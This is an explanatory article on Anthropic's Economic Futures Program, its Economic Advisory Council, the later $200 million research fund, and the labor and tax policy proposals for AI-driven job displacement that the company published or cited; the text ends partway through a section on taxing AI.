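# Anthropic's Economic Futures Program and Economic Advisory Council

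## How the program and the council began, and how they changed

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude, launched its Economic Futures Program on 27 June 2025. The program pays for research on AI's economic effects, holds policy symposia and releases data. Two months before the launch, the company had named an Economic Advisory Council of outside economists to advise it on its economic research. In June 2026 Anthropic replaced the program's small grants with a $200 million research fund and published its own proposals for how the US government should respond if AI causes unemployment.

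### The Economic Index and a warning about jobs

Anthropic's economic work started with the Economic Index, a recurring public dataset and series of reports on the work tasks people use Claude for. Anthropic began it in February 2025 and had produced two studies by late June, as SiliconANGLE reported in *New Anthropic initiative will fund research into the economic impact of AI* (2025). The Index draws on conversations with Claude, millions of which Anthropic's economists analyze with Clio, a privacy-preserving tool, according to a company job posting, *Regional Research Economist, Economic Research* (2026). In September 2025, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, turned to how unevenly places and businesses had adopted AI. The fifth report, listed on Anthropic's *Economic Research* page, covers use in February 2026.

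In Germany, Anthropic found especially high use per person for calibrating, troubleshooting and repairing equipment. In France, use for information about dining, shopping and nightlife was four times the global average. But the Index records only what people ask one company's model to do, so it can't show whether a German manufacturer then hired fewer technicians, and most of the public argument is about jobs.

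That argument got louder in late May 2025, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact* (Albergotti, 2025) tied the new program to that prediction and reported that the prediction had upset the Trump administration. Anthropic left the prediction out of its launch statement, where it wrote more mildly of "early signs of AI's impact on the workforce" and argued that publishing data was not enough without discussing possible solutions.

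Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, rejected Amodei's prediction in the week of the launch. "We've seen no evidence of this," Lightcap said, adding that OpenAI worked with businesses of every kind and had not yet seen them replace entry-level workers wholesale. The two were partly addressing different questions, since Amodei was forecasting five years ahead and Lightcap was describing the present. Albergotti asked Sarah Heck, who ran Anthropic's policy programs and partnerships, how current statistics could reveal the effects of future tools. Heck answered that people had already adopted AI widely enough for effects to show up in existing data, if researchers looked hard. Researchers could also build their methods before any larger shock arrived.

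### The Economic Advisory Council

Anthropic announced the council on 28 April 2025, a month before Amodei's warning, so the warning can help explain the program but not the council. PYMNTS listed eight members in *Anthropic Forms Council to Explore AI’s Economic Implications*. Verdict named the same eight and reported that Anthropic planned to add members as its research progressed. The affiliations below come from Shapiro's *Anthropic Forms Economic Advisory Council to Guide AI Impact Research*.

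| Member | Affiliation in April 2025 | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Tyler Cowen | George Mason University; chairman of the Mercatus Center | Public policy and growth; co-author of the blog Marginal Revolution |
| Oeindrila Dube | University of Chicago | Conflict and poverty |
| John Horton | MIT Sloan School of Management | Online labor markets and market design |
| Anton Korinek | University of Virginia | The economics of advanced AI |
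| John List | University of Chicago | Field experiments |
| Ioana Marinescu | University of Pennsylvania | Labor markets and employers' power over wages |
| Tomas Philipson | Former acting chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers | Health economics |
| Silvana Tenreyro | London School of Economics | Macroeconomics; former member of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee |

The council's members span a fairly wide political range. Philipson served in the first Trump White House, and Marinescu was principal economist at the Justice Department's antitrust division from 2022 to 2024, according to the Kleinman Center's *Ioana Marinescu*. Korinek was the only member whose main subject was already advanced AI.

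Sources disagree about the size of the council. Hendrick, in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*, a notice from Korinek's business school, counted ten members. Eight is the better-supported number for the founding group, because three outlets printed the same eight names and Hendrick named only Korinek. Hendrick wrote after Amodei's warning, about a month or more after the announcement. Anthropic may have added two people in between, but no public announcement of them has turned up.

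The council's stated role is to advise on AI's effects on labor markets, economic growth and "broader socioeconomic systems", but its work seems to be narrower and more technical. Korinek described the job to Hendrick as guiding research and giving feedback on Anthropic's assessments of economic impact. In a June 2026 interview on the podcast Justified Posteriors, which Empiricrafting transcribed, Marinescu described giving feedback on which data about Claude's use would be helpful to release, which checks the company should run on them, and how to convey how representative they are. Representativeness matters a good deal because the dataset covers one company's customers. Nobody describes the council as having a vote, a budget or a veto over what Anthropic publishes.

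Korinek took no pay, to stay independent as a researcher. It is unclear whether the other seven are paid, because neither press reports of Anthropic's announcement nor the members' profiles mention it. The membership otherwise looks stable. Horton lists himself as a council member from 2025 to the present, and Marinescu was still speaking as a member in mid-2026.

### What the original program offered

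Anthropic gave the program three parts: grants for outside research, forums for policy proposals, and an expansion of the Economic Index into datasets that follow AI use over time. The company reasoned that better data would support better research, which would inform policy.

Anthropic offered research awards of $10,000 to $50,000, plus $5,000 in credits for running analyses on Claude and some advice on working with Index data. It wanted original empirical studies of AI's effects on jobs, productivity or income distribution, mainly from academic economists, data scientists and doctoral students. Recipients had six months to present and share their findings. Albergotti reported that Anthropic planned to award 20 to 50 grants worldwide. Heck wanted the program to draw on researchers of varied ideological backgrounds and to be as "politically agnostic" as possible.

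Those figures put the cash cost of the first round between $200,000 and $2.5 million. Investors had recently valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion. A grant of this size can still be useful, since $50,000 will buy access to a payroll dataset or pay a research assistant. The six-month limit probably restricted researchers more than the amount of money did. It suits an economist who already has the data and an idea for using them, but it rules out projects such as a trial of a retraining course, which would need to measure what people earn a year or several years later.

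For the policy forums, Anthropic asked for briefs of two to three pages on measures that governments or organizations could adopt within 18 months. The briefs had to name specific policy levers and explain how to bring the relevant parties on board. Authors who wanted to present in Washington had to submit by 25 July, four weeks after the launch. Anthropic offered selected authors travel, accommodation and an honorarium, and possibly later support for putting their ideas into practice.

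The 18-month test fits awkwardly with some of the questions Anthropic posed alongside it, such as how tax systems should adapt as AI changes the relative productivity of capital and labor, and how states could stay solvent through an economic transformation. A legislature can extend an unemployment benefit in 18 months, but rebuilding a tax system usually takes much longer.

Anthropic expected to make the first research awards in mid-August 2025. The program's original page, now closed to applications, names no recipients, and no known paper acknowledges an Economic Futures award. Such papers may well exist, since economists often credit a funder only in a footnote to a working paper that appears long after the grant. Still, the program promised findings within six months, and without a visible list of them, outsiders can't judge whether the small, fast grants worked.

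### The symposia in Washington and London

The policy forums are better documented. Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy hosted the first, a half-day event in Washington in September 2025. Amodei opened it by calling for urgent thinking about how to share the wealth that AI creates. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and then its head of policy, discussed jobs, geopolitics, energy and economic policy in a conversation that Cowen moderated. This was one of the few times a council member has appeared publicly at the program's events.

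Andreas Kern, a teaching professor at McCourt, presented on using AI to warn early of financial downturns and described central banks looking for patterns in the stability of their banking systems. Kern also expected AI to profoundly affect the distribution of income and argued that governments would have to manage perceptions of fairness as carefully as the economic changes. Other talks covered subjects ranging from small businesses to the US immigration system. The McCourt School of Public Policy identified no other presenter of a proposal in *McCourt and Anthropic explore the promise and uncertainty posed by AI's impacts* and did not explain how the organizers had chosen among the submissions. In October Anthropic published nine categories of outside policy ideas, without endorsing them all.

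The London School of Economics (LSE) hosted the second symposium, also a half-day event, on 5 November 2025. Anthropic expected more than a hundred people from government, universities and civil society. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, presented the latest Economic Index findings. LSE and Anthropic had jointly run an open call for proposals, and LSE's *Symposium explores the policy and research priorities* (2025) names three outside speakers: Anna Thomas of the Institute for the Future of Work, Anna Valero of LSE's Centre for Economic Performance, and Maximilian Kasy, an economist at Oxford. The symposium included both proposals from the call and research by established figures. LSE did not distinguish between the two groups, so it's unclear which of the three speakers, if any, were selected through the call.

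The day ended with three roundtables, on labor market interventions and automation, on fiscal policy and social insurance, and on governments' capacity to measure what is happening. Valero and Tim Besley, an LSE economist, were among the chairs. Cosmina Dorobantu, a professor in practice at LSE's Data Science Institute, raised the underlying question of whether AI would lower the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital.

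### Partners, Europe and the Anthropic Institute

Anthropic also sought outside research through partnerships with research institutions. It gave economists at the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute access to Claude's business version, training in using AI for economic research, and workshops on Anthropic's own measurements. In return, the company hoped for better methods for studying productivity, changes in the skills that jobs require, and who gains or loses. Anthropic described this partnership as an extension of the Economic Index and did not mention the Economic Futures Program, which suggests that the partnership came first. Two council members, List and Dube, teach at Chicago, and Dube co-directs an initiative at the institute.

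Anthropic also used the London symposium to launch the program's European branch. It offered researchers in the UK and the EU the same mix of grants, Claude credits and forums, and promised more detailed data on how Europeans use AI. Anthropic did not state in its announcement how much it would spend on the expansion.

A larger change came in March 2026, when the company set up the Anthropic Institute, as Waters reported in *Anthropic to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* (2026). The institute brings together three existing research groups under Clark: the economics team, a team that studies how people use AI, and a team that tests the limits of the models' capabilities. Anthropic argued that the institute could use information that only the builders of the most advanced systems have, and promised to report on it candidly.

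Korinek then moved from adviser to staff, taking leave from Virginia to join the economics team and lead work on how transformative AI could reshape economic activity. As an adviser, Korinek had declined a fee to remain independent. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether Korinek would keep the council seat, but Brookings' *Anton Korinek* profile still lists the membership. The first large product of the move was a model of the US economy in 2030, which Anthropic published as *Scenarios for our Economic Future* in September 2026.

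Other economists joined too. Zoë Hitzig came from OpenAI to connect the economics work to the training of models, and Charles Jones of Stanford joined the company's research arm, according to The American Conservative. McCrory, who was chief economist by September 2026, told a Harvard audience that the team was exploring whether Anthropic could steer its technology toward complementing workers instead of replacing them. "I don't actually know if it's possible or not," McCrory said, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). This goal is more ambitious than counting the tasks people bring to Claude, because it concerns what the company builds.

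On 9 July 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appointed Ben Bernanke as a trustee. Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 and won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2022. The trust is an independent body that can appoint members of Anthropic's board. Its trustees choose their own successors in consultation with the company. They hold no equity, take no share of profits and are paid only for their time and service, according to Anthropic's announcement. Bernanke is not on the Economic Advisory Council, but he will also advise on the company's economic research, which overlaps with the council's job. As a trustee, he has formal power that the council's members lack.

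### From small grants to a $200 million fund

On 10 June 2026 Anthropic pledged $200 million to its Economic Futures Research Fund, ABC News reported in *Anthropic pledges $200M to research AI's economic impact* (2026). The pledge was 80 times the maximum cash cost of the original round of grants, and about 0.02% of the company's value that week, which Gamboa put at $965 billion in *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the fund would pay for research trials and evaluations of public policies it considered promising, but found few other details available at the launch.

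The company announced a separate $150 million for a fellowship, Claude Corps. Cabili reported in *Anthropic is committing $150 million to place AI fellows inside U.S. nonprofits* (2026) that it will train 1,000 fellows and place them for a year at more than 400 US nonprofits. That is $150,000 per fellow, including training and administration costs. The fellows will help charities use AI more effectively, though Gamboa's headline quoted a skeptic as saying "The fox can’t guard the henhouse". The fellowship mostly spreads the use of AI, so adding the two sums would overstate what Anthropic has promised for economic research.

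Anthropic's economics team still lists the Economic Futures Program on its *Economics* page, but the link now opens a description of the fund.

The research question has changed along with the funding. In 2025 Anthropic mainly asked grant applicants to measure AI's effects on the economy. *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), published on 22 July, asked for studies of interventions, from workplace experiments and retraining to income support and giving workers a stake in AI-driven growth. Some of those interventions are Anthropic's own proposals. Its Economic Policy Framework (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, sets out separate responses for unemployment of about 5%, about 10% and record levels. The fund's *Economic Futures* page cites that framework in two of the five research priorities. One of the two concerns pre-distributive capital accounts, which are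 investment accounts that people would receive before AI disrupts their work. Anthropic acknowledges on the page that such accounts have "limited direct empirical precedent at scale".

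## Labor policy: retraining workers, insuring their income, or slowing displacement

Anthropic has published policy proposals for workers in two documents. *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (October 2025) lists outside ideas that the company did not necessarily endorse. Many came from people who had submitted proposals to the Georgetown symposium, according to Anthropic's *Economic Futures Symposium proposals*. The Economic Policy Framework (June 2026) gives the company's own position on what the US government should do.

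### From a list of ideas to a company position

Anthropic sorted the list's nine categories by how badly AI might disrupt work. Four were for nearly any scenario: training grants, tax incentives for keeping and retraining workers, closing corporate tax loopholes, and faster permits for data centers and power lines. Anthropic had already been advocating faster permits. Two categories were for a moderate scenario, in which AI measurably cut wages and jobs: special assistance for displaced workers and taxes on computing or AI output. The other three were for a fast-moving scenario and dealt with public revenue and ownership.

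In the framework, Anthropic replaced these loose scenarios with unemployment rates.

| Tier | US unemployment | Main labor measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5%, with rapid job turnover | Wage insurance, tax credits for retaining workers, easier occupational licensing, training grants, better job matching |
| 2 | About 10% | Automatic extension of unemployment insurance, aid for hard-hit industries, monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out |
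| 3 | Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, more public spending on care, teaching and similar work |

Anthropic kept training grants and retention incentives from the list, and left aid for displaced workers at the middle level. It moved taxes on AI use from the moderate scenario to the most extreme one, where it names them only as candidates. It dropped permitting reform and closing corporate loopholes, and added wage insurance, licensing reform and automatic benefit extensions.

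Anthropic's position on employers also became firmer. In October the company hoped to encourage research and debate. By June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that voluntary action by companies "isn't a substitute for a government response". Anthropic also asked for rules requiring AI developers, including itself, to report how customers use their products and what happens to workers.

Anthropic chose unemployment as the main trigger because people understand it and governments measure it regularly, but it is probably a late signal. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* recommends watching hiring and labor force participation instead, since many of the people AI affects may never enter the workforce, drop out of it, or work fewer hours than they want. A graduate who gives up looking for a first job, for example, does not count as unemployed.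 Anthropic also wants governments to monitor participation, underemployment and wages, but it gave numbers only for unemployment.

### Training workers and keeping them on the payroll

Abigail Ball and Oren Cass, of the conservative think tank American Compass, propose paying employers $10,000 a year for creating formal trainee positions. Employers could run the training themselves or with an industry group, a union or a community college. Ball and Cass would fund the plan from existing higher education subsidies, and Anthropic suggested that a tax on AI consumption could also fund it. The plan is attractive because an employer with a vacancy knows which skills the job needs, while a government training office often has to guess.

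The evidence Anthropic cites partly supports this design. Traditional government retraining has a mixed record, but shorter programs that work with specific employers and industries have significantly raised participants' incomes. But those programs place people in occupations with strong demand, so they may work much less well if AI reduces demand in many occupations at once. A grant can also pay a firm for training it would have provided anyway.

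Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, blames the tax code. Under a law that Congress passed in July 2025, a firm can deduct the full cost of an AI server in the year it buys one. Sharfuddin (2025), in *A Proactive Response to AI-Driven Job Displacement*, lists six ways in which the tax code treats training less generously. Some examples:

- Education doesn't qualify for a deduction if it prepares someone for a new trade, or if it only meets the minimum requirements of the present one.
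- Tax-free educational assistance stops at $5,250 per worker a year. Congress set that limit in 1986, and it would be about $15,500 in today's dollars.
- Owners with more than 5% of a firm can receive no more than 5% of the benefits from its assistance program. This shuts out self-employed people without staff, who run about 84% of US businesses.

Sharfuddin would remove all six and let firms deduct any genuine job-related training immediately. The case against the rule about new trades looks strongest, because that rule excludes the training a worker needs when their occupation is disappearing. Sharfuddin also points out that firms tend to spend too little on portable skills, since workers can take them to a competitor.

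The Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that the tax code doesn't favor automation, because firms can fully deduct workers' pay. The tax analyst Adam Michel similarly argues in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that the 2025 law only gave equipment the same treatment as labor. Sharfuddin agrees that wages are deductible but compares machines with training, so both sides can be right. But Sharfuddin probably overstates the penalty on employers. If a course fails the tests, the firm can generally still deduct its cost as pay, but the worker owes tax on that amount. The reform would therefore help mainly by sparing workers that tax.

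It's also unclear how much extra training a tax break would produce. Sharfuddin cites a study by Leuven and Oosterbeek of an additional tax deduction for training workers aged 40 or older. Training rose by about 15–20% at age 40, but mostly because firms changed whom they trained and when.

Anthropic's framework goes further than deductions, proposing multi-year tax credits for companies that adopt AI and move their existing workers into substantially different roles. The argument is that a worker who loses a job bears costs that the employer doesn't, such as months without pay and skills that nobody else wants, so an employer who ignores those costs will lay off too many people too quickly.

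Anthropic acknowledges drawbacks to retention credits. It cites work by Giupponi and Landais on subsidies for keeping workers during recessions, which preserved jobs but could also prop up firms with low productivity. This can keep workers from moving to better firms. Anthropic also mentions fraud in a pandemic relief program. A tax authority would have to decide whether a role was "substantially different" or just had a new title. Windfall Trust objects that retention credits protect people who already have jobs, when the first sign of trouble may be that companies stop hiring.

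Licensing reform is more modest and easier to defend. About 24% of US workers hold a license or certification. Anthropic proposes giving federal money to states that recognize each other's licenses or shorten the path to qualifying, without loosening the rules on what licensed workers may do. It cites evidence from Kleiner and Soltas that licensing lowers employment and raises prices without a matching benefit. If that is right, the reform is worth making even if AI displaces very few workers.

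### Insuring workers' income

Marinescu, the labor economist on Anthropic's council, proposes AI Adjustment Insurance in *Resilient by Design* (2025). The program would be modeled on Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the US program for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. It would combine longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance, which pays part of the difference in pay when someone takes a lower-paid job.

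Marinescu wants Congress to legislate now, partly because it may take too long to act once layoffs have begun. Another reason is fairness. In the interview that Empiricrafting transcribed, Marinescu argued that society has chosen to let AI spread quickly, as it once chose free trade, and owes something to the people who lose out as a result. Marinescu also wants workers to know in advance that they are covered.

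The usual objection to generous benefits is that they discourage people from looking for work. Marinescu answers that this matters much less when unemployment is high. If 100 people are competing for 20 jobs and some of them send fewer applications, employers will still fill all 20.

Proving that AI caused a particular layoff is a harder problem, because companies can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Marinescu suggested checking whether the worker's occupation is highly exposed to AI and whether the firm has recently invested in AI, but accepted that any such test would wrongly include some people and exclude others.

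Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning propose a similar program, Automation Adjustment Assistance, which would start at about $700 million a year and grow or shrink with the number of people AI displaces. Manning, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, had already made the case to the US government for a scalable program in March 2025. *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* (Manning, 2025) proposed that the Labor Department explore giving high-risk occupations aid that could expand in response to data on automation and job changes.

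Mittal and Manning intend $700 million only as a starting point, and the program would have to expand enormously if unemployment rose sharply. With a US labor force of 170 million, a rise in unemployment from 5% to 10% would put another 8.5 million people out of work. Divided among them, $700 million would give each about $82 for the year. Paying each of them $10,000 would cost $85 billion, roughly 120 times as much. Not all of them would have lost their jobs to AI, but the program would still need far more than $700 million.

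TAA never had that flexibility. Congress capped its funding, and Marinescu blames the cap for the small number of people the program helped. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) likewise concludes that TAA failed to reach many of the workers it was meant for. Congress gave the program $741 million in 2019 and $47 million in 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Federal Unemployment Benefits and Allowances*. The department's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025) reports 6,886 participants in fiscal 2023, when the program was already winding down. A successor could easily fail in the same way if it needed a new vote in Congress each time it grew.

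The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* opposes any AI-specific program because nobody knows which workers AI will displace, and past guesses have been poor. A decade ago, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton suggested that hospitals stop training radiologists, who are now in high demand. A program for radiologists would have wasted its money. The article instead recommends repairing unemployment insurance, which already exists in all 50 states and does not require anyone to establish why a job disappeared.

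Anthropic's framework comes closer to this view than the October list did. Its main proposal for Tier 2 is to expand unemployment insurance. Congress created an Extended Benefits program in 1970 for states with high unemployment, but it can start late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to add emergency extensions. Anthropic suggests making extensions automatic and uniform across states. It cites studies of the Great Recession and the pandemic in which longer or larger benefits did little to discourage job search and helped families keep up essential spending.

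Unemployment insurance doesn't help graduates who have never had a job, and its benefits run out. Anthropic would add monthly payments for these graduates and for people whose benefits have run out, with more for those who take jobs in fields with shortages, such as healthcare and childcare. States would also need better computer systems, because during the pandemic many took months to deliver emergency extensions and paid out billions of dollars improperly.

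#### The evidence on wage insurance

Wage insurance has the most striking evidence of any of these proposals. TAA offered it to workers aged 50 or older and paid up to half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog. Someone who went from a $50,000 job to a $42,000 one could receive up to $4,000 a year. NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* explains that people may rush into poorly matched jobs and remain on low pay after the subsidy ends.

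Hyman, Kovak and Leive compared displaced workers just above and just below the age cutoff for wage insurance. Eligible workers were more likely to be employed in the short run and earned more in total over the long run, mostly because they spent less time out of work. Even on conservative assumptions, the program paid for itself through lower unemployment payments and higher tax revenue.

Results from other countries are weaker. In a randomized Canadian experiment, the government offered to make up part of the lost earnings of unemployed people who went back to work quickly. Greenwood (2000) reported only a small, short-lived effect on displaced workers and none on people who claimed unemployment benefits repeatedly. Anthropic cites both a study of the Canadian project and a German evaluation as less encouraging than the US evidence.

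One possible reason for the gap is that the American workers would otherwise have been in standard TAA, which paid extended benefits during mandatory training. Wage insurance let them skip the training and go straight to a job, so some of the gain may have come from leaving a program that kept people out of work for a long time. The savings would probably be smaller for workers on ordinary unemployment insurance, which ends sooner.

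Wage insurance may also work less well when many people receive it. Marinescu acknowledged in the Empiricrafting interview that it increases competition for the jobs people move into. Job-search assistance has the same problem, and it stops working when too many people in one labor market receive it. So a shortage of jobs makes generous unemployment benefits safer but wage insurance less effective. That fits Anthropic's decision to put wage insurance in Tier 1, but it fits poorly with the company's plan to pay more of it, for longer, in Tier 3, when far fewer jobs would be available.

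### Slowing or steering displacement

Anthropic would support "regulations and incentives at the firm level" to slow AI's displacement of workers if disruption reached Tier 2 levels and exceeded the economy's ability to adapt, a surprising position for a company that sells AI. It insists that these measures apply to everyone. Suppose two insurers could each replace half their claims staff with AI. If one waits two years so that people can retrain or retire, the other can cut its prices and take the first one's customers. A rule that binds both removes that disadvantage, at least for firms that don't face foreign competitors outside the rule.

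The proposal is vague. Anthropic specifies no rate of displacement and no agency to enforce one, and it is unclear which firms would have to slow down. Windfall Trust reads the passage as conditional support for slowing AI development, but Anthropic writes about "rollout" and displacement, which sounds more like limits on how employers use AI. In its shorter summary, Anthropic mentions only incentives in this context, not regulations. Because Anthropic's support depends on uniform rules, the proposal doesn't commit the company to anything until the government acts.

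Anthropic cites Korinek, now on its staff, and the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz for the economic theory. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) argues that how good an innovation is for workers depends on whether it complements labor, how much the affected workers earn compared with others, and how much of the product's value goes to labor. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek contrasts self-driving vehicles, which could eliminate millions of driving jobs, with AI assistants that guide less-skilled workers through complex tasks. Governments could encourage such assistants by taxing labor less, choosing which research to fund, and giving workers a say in what their employers adopt.

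In the model, steering is worth more when the safety net is inefficient, because higher wages then provide some of the support that taxes and benefits deliver poorly. As technology devalues labor, the benefit of steering rises at first but falls beyond a critical threshold, and redistribution becomes the better policy.

This supports Anthropic's proposal only indirectly, because Korinek and Stiglitz focus mainly on the kind of technology people build, while a pacing rule governs how fast employers use it. Marinescu pointed to more relevant theoretical work, in which slowing the spread of a technology a little can make society better off if workers struggle to borrow money or change jobs. That work supports a small delay but doesn't establish how long it should be.

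McCrory told the Harvard audience that Anthropic's economics team is exploring whether the company could do some of this steering itself. The moderator, economist Jason Furman, asked whether a model that replaced his research assistant would count as augmentation or displacement. McCrory said it would be both, because it would augment Furman and displace the assistant, The Harvard Crimson reported.

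Steering is hard for an AI company because the same model can help one worker and replace another, so someone has to decide whose job matters more. Under Korinek and Stiglitz's criteria, the assistant's lower pay would count against the tool. McCrory said that Anthropic shouldn't make such choices unilaterally and that the team's research should help society make them. McCrory also expects AI to widen inequality between workers, because mainly higher-paid people are adopting it.

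Unlike proposals to slow displacement, faster permitting would speed up the construction of AI infrastructure. Anthropic said in October 2025 that environmental and land-use approvals delay data centers, that state reviews can extend the construction of new transmission lines to ten years or more, and that power plants typically wait four to six years to connect to the grid. The growth-first argument is that building faster creates jobs and raises productivity, and that a richer country can more easily afford to help people who lose out. Cowen, a member of Anthropic's council, briefly endorsed permitting reform: "I am all for permitting reform—the energy sector included."

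Anthropic needs data centers, so it would profit from faster permits. It could want both more computing capacity and slower layoffs without contradiction, but cheaper and more abundant AI would give employers more reason to replace people, a tension neither document addresses.

### Whether the jobs come back

The choice between these policies depends largely on whether displacement is temporary. Research by Feigenbaum and Gross on telephone operators, cited in The Argument, gives some reason to think it is. When their jobs were automated in the last century, the operators suffered, but later generations found other work. If AI follows that pattern, it makes sense to help people through the transition with training, wage insurance and temporary benefits. Marinescu thinks a massive net loss of jobs is not the most likely outcome, but wants a broad cash payment ready in case it happens.

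Anthropic warns that some measures for a temporary shock could make a lasting one worse by "entrenching the link between income and employment". Wage insurance pays only people who find another job, and retention credits help only workers who have an employer. If there were permanently too few jobs, both would direct public money toward people who still had work. Anthropic expects to phase out some of its early measures in that case, but employers that had come to rely on the credits would have a strong reason to lobby to keep them.

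Unemployment insurance is easier to adapt. As benefits were extended for longer, Anthropic would gradually move everyone toward the same basic payment, because it becomes harder to justify paying people according to a job they lost years ago. It is difficult to know when to start, because an unemployment rate of 10% looks the same in a deep recession as in the early stages of a permanent decline in the demand for labor.

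## Fiscal policy: repairing existing taxes, taxing AI, or giving the public a stake

A government would have to pay for longer benefits and monthly payments just as AI was shrinking the wages it taxes. The economists whose work Anthropic has published or cited variously propose repairing existing taxes, taxing AI itself, or giving the public a stake in the companies that profit from it.

### Why a falling labor share strains the budget

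Korinek and Lee Lockwood, his colleague at the University of Virginia, wrote in *The future of tax policy* (2026) that about three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labor. Payroll taxes bring in about 36% of federal revenue and individual income taxes about 49%, and around a fifth of the income tax comes from business and investment income. Anthropic adds in its Economic Policy Framework that effective tax rates are substantially higher on labor than on capital. If income shifts from workers to owners, the government collects a smaller share of the economy while more people need support.

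In an example with invented numbers, national income is 100. Labor income is 60, taxed at 25%, and capital income is 40, taxed at 10%, so the government collects 15 + 4 = 19. AI then doubles national income to 200, while the labor share falls from 60% to 30%. Labor income is still 60 and yields 15 in tax, while capital income rises to 140 and yields 14. Total revenue rises to 29 but falls from 19% to 14.5% of national income.

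The government in this example has more money than before, but whether it has enough depends on what it has to pay for. If benefits and public salaries stay where they were, it has an extra 10 to spend. If they keep pace with average income, the old programs cost 38 and the government is 9 short. Without any growth, the fall in the labor share would have cut revenue to 14.5, and income would have to grow by about 31% to bring revenue back to 19.

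Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* supports a new tax but concedes that very rapid growth could offset the damage to the tax base. Anthropic notes that rapid productivity growth has historically improved public finances, but warns that the US may enter this period with large deficits.

The Tax Foundation's point that firms can deduct wages in full doesn't answer the argument. The deduction affects whether a firm prefers a worker or a machine, but revenue also depends on the tax that workers and owners pay on what they receive. In a companion working paper, *Public finance in the age of AI* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood show that the most a labor tax can raise, as a share of output, approaches zero as capital's share approaches 100%, because even a tax that took all wages could raise no more than labor's share of output. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and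 Lee Lockwood* (2025), Matthew Weinzierl of Harvard Business School, who reviewed the paper, compares the possible change in public finance to the creation of the welfare state and the modern income tax.

### Repairing and broadening existing taxes

David Gamage, a tax policy expert whose ideas Anthropic included in its October 2025 policy list, would start with existing business taxes. He would close the "partnership gap", which lets large businesses avoid tax at the company level by organizing as partnerships, whose profits pass straight to the partners.

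Gamage would also make it harder for companies to move profits to tax havens. AI could increase this profit shifting, because more profit would come from software and other intangible assets that a company can register almost anywhere. Under the proposal, governments would treat a multinational and all its subsidiaries as one business and divide its profit according to where its customers are. If a group earned $10 billion worldwide and made 5% of its sales in Ohio, Ohio would tax $500 million of profit, whichever subsidiary owned the software.

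A more novel proposal would add a low-rate wealth tax, charged on the value of businesses, to the tax on their income. Companies can use accounting to hide income, and assets can be hard to value, so Gamage argues that the two taxes together are harder to avoid than either alone. A company worth $500 billion that reported no profit would owe no income tax, but a 0.2% wealth tax would collect $1 billion. Gamage compares the wealth tax to an investment manager's annual fee, and the income tax to the manager's cut of the gains.

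The main objection comes from standard tax theory, which separates the normal return on an investment from "rents". The normal return is what investors need before they will put up the money. Rents are anything beyond that, for example from a monopoly. A government can tax rents heavily without discouraging investment, but a tax on a company's whole value also takes some of the normal return. A low rate limits the harm. Some tax economists don't accept the theory's advice to exempt the normal return. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez recommend taxing capital income without that exemption.

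Horton, a member of Anthropic's council, favors a value-added tax (VAT). The US is the only G7 country without one. Each business charges VAT on its sales and reclaims the VAT it paid to suppliers, so the final customer bears the cost. Horton calls the tax "non-distortionary and to an extent, self-enforcing". It's partly self-enforcing because a baker needs an invoice from the miller to reclaim the VAT on flour, which makes the miller's sale hard to hide. Anthropic adds that the invoices would show governments in detail how production was changing.

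Calling a consumption tax "non-distortionary" is too strong while most people still work for a living. Korinek and Lockwood point out that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a tax on existing wealth. It therefore discourages work somewhat, because each hour's pay buys less. But that effect shrinks as labor becomes less important, and the tax also reaches people who live off their investments.

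The better-known objection is that consumption taxes take a larger share of income from poorer people, who spend more of what they earn. Korinek and Lockwood reply that governments should judge taxes and benefits together. Suppose a 20% tax pays for an equal payment of $12,000 to each household. A household that spends $40,000 pays $8,000 in tax and ends up $4,000 ahead, while one that spends $400,000 ends up $68,000 behind. Their argument depends on the payment being made, and a later Congress could cut it and keep the tax.

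### Taxing AI

Anthropic cites Korinek and Lockwood's essay *Preserving Fiscal Stability in the Age of Transformative AI* (2025) for the shrinking-tax-base argument. Their working paper sets out which taxes would suit which kind of economy:

| Economy | Taxes on labor | Taxes on consumption | Taxes on capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Main role | Supporting role | Supporting role |
| Machines do most work, but people are still the main consumers | Irrelevant | Main role | Supporting role |
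| AI systems also absorb most resources | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Main role |

As long as people are the main consumers, the government can still reach most of the economy by taxing what they buy. A token tax, which is a tax on units of AI-generated text sold to users, fits this approach if only final users pay it, so Korinek and Lockwood would exempt business use. Without that exemption, a law firm that used AI to draft a contract would pay the tax, which would raise prices for its client and then for the client's customers.

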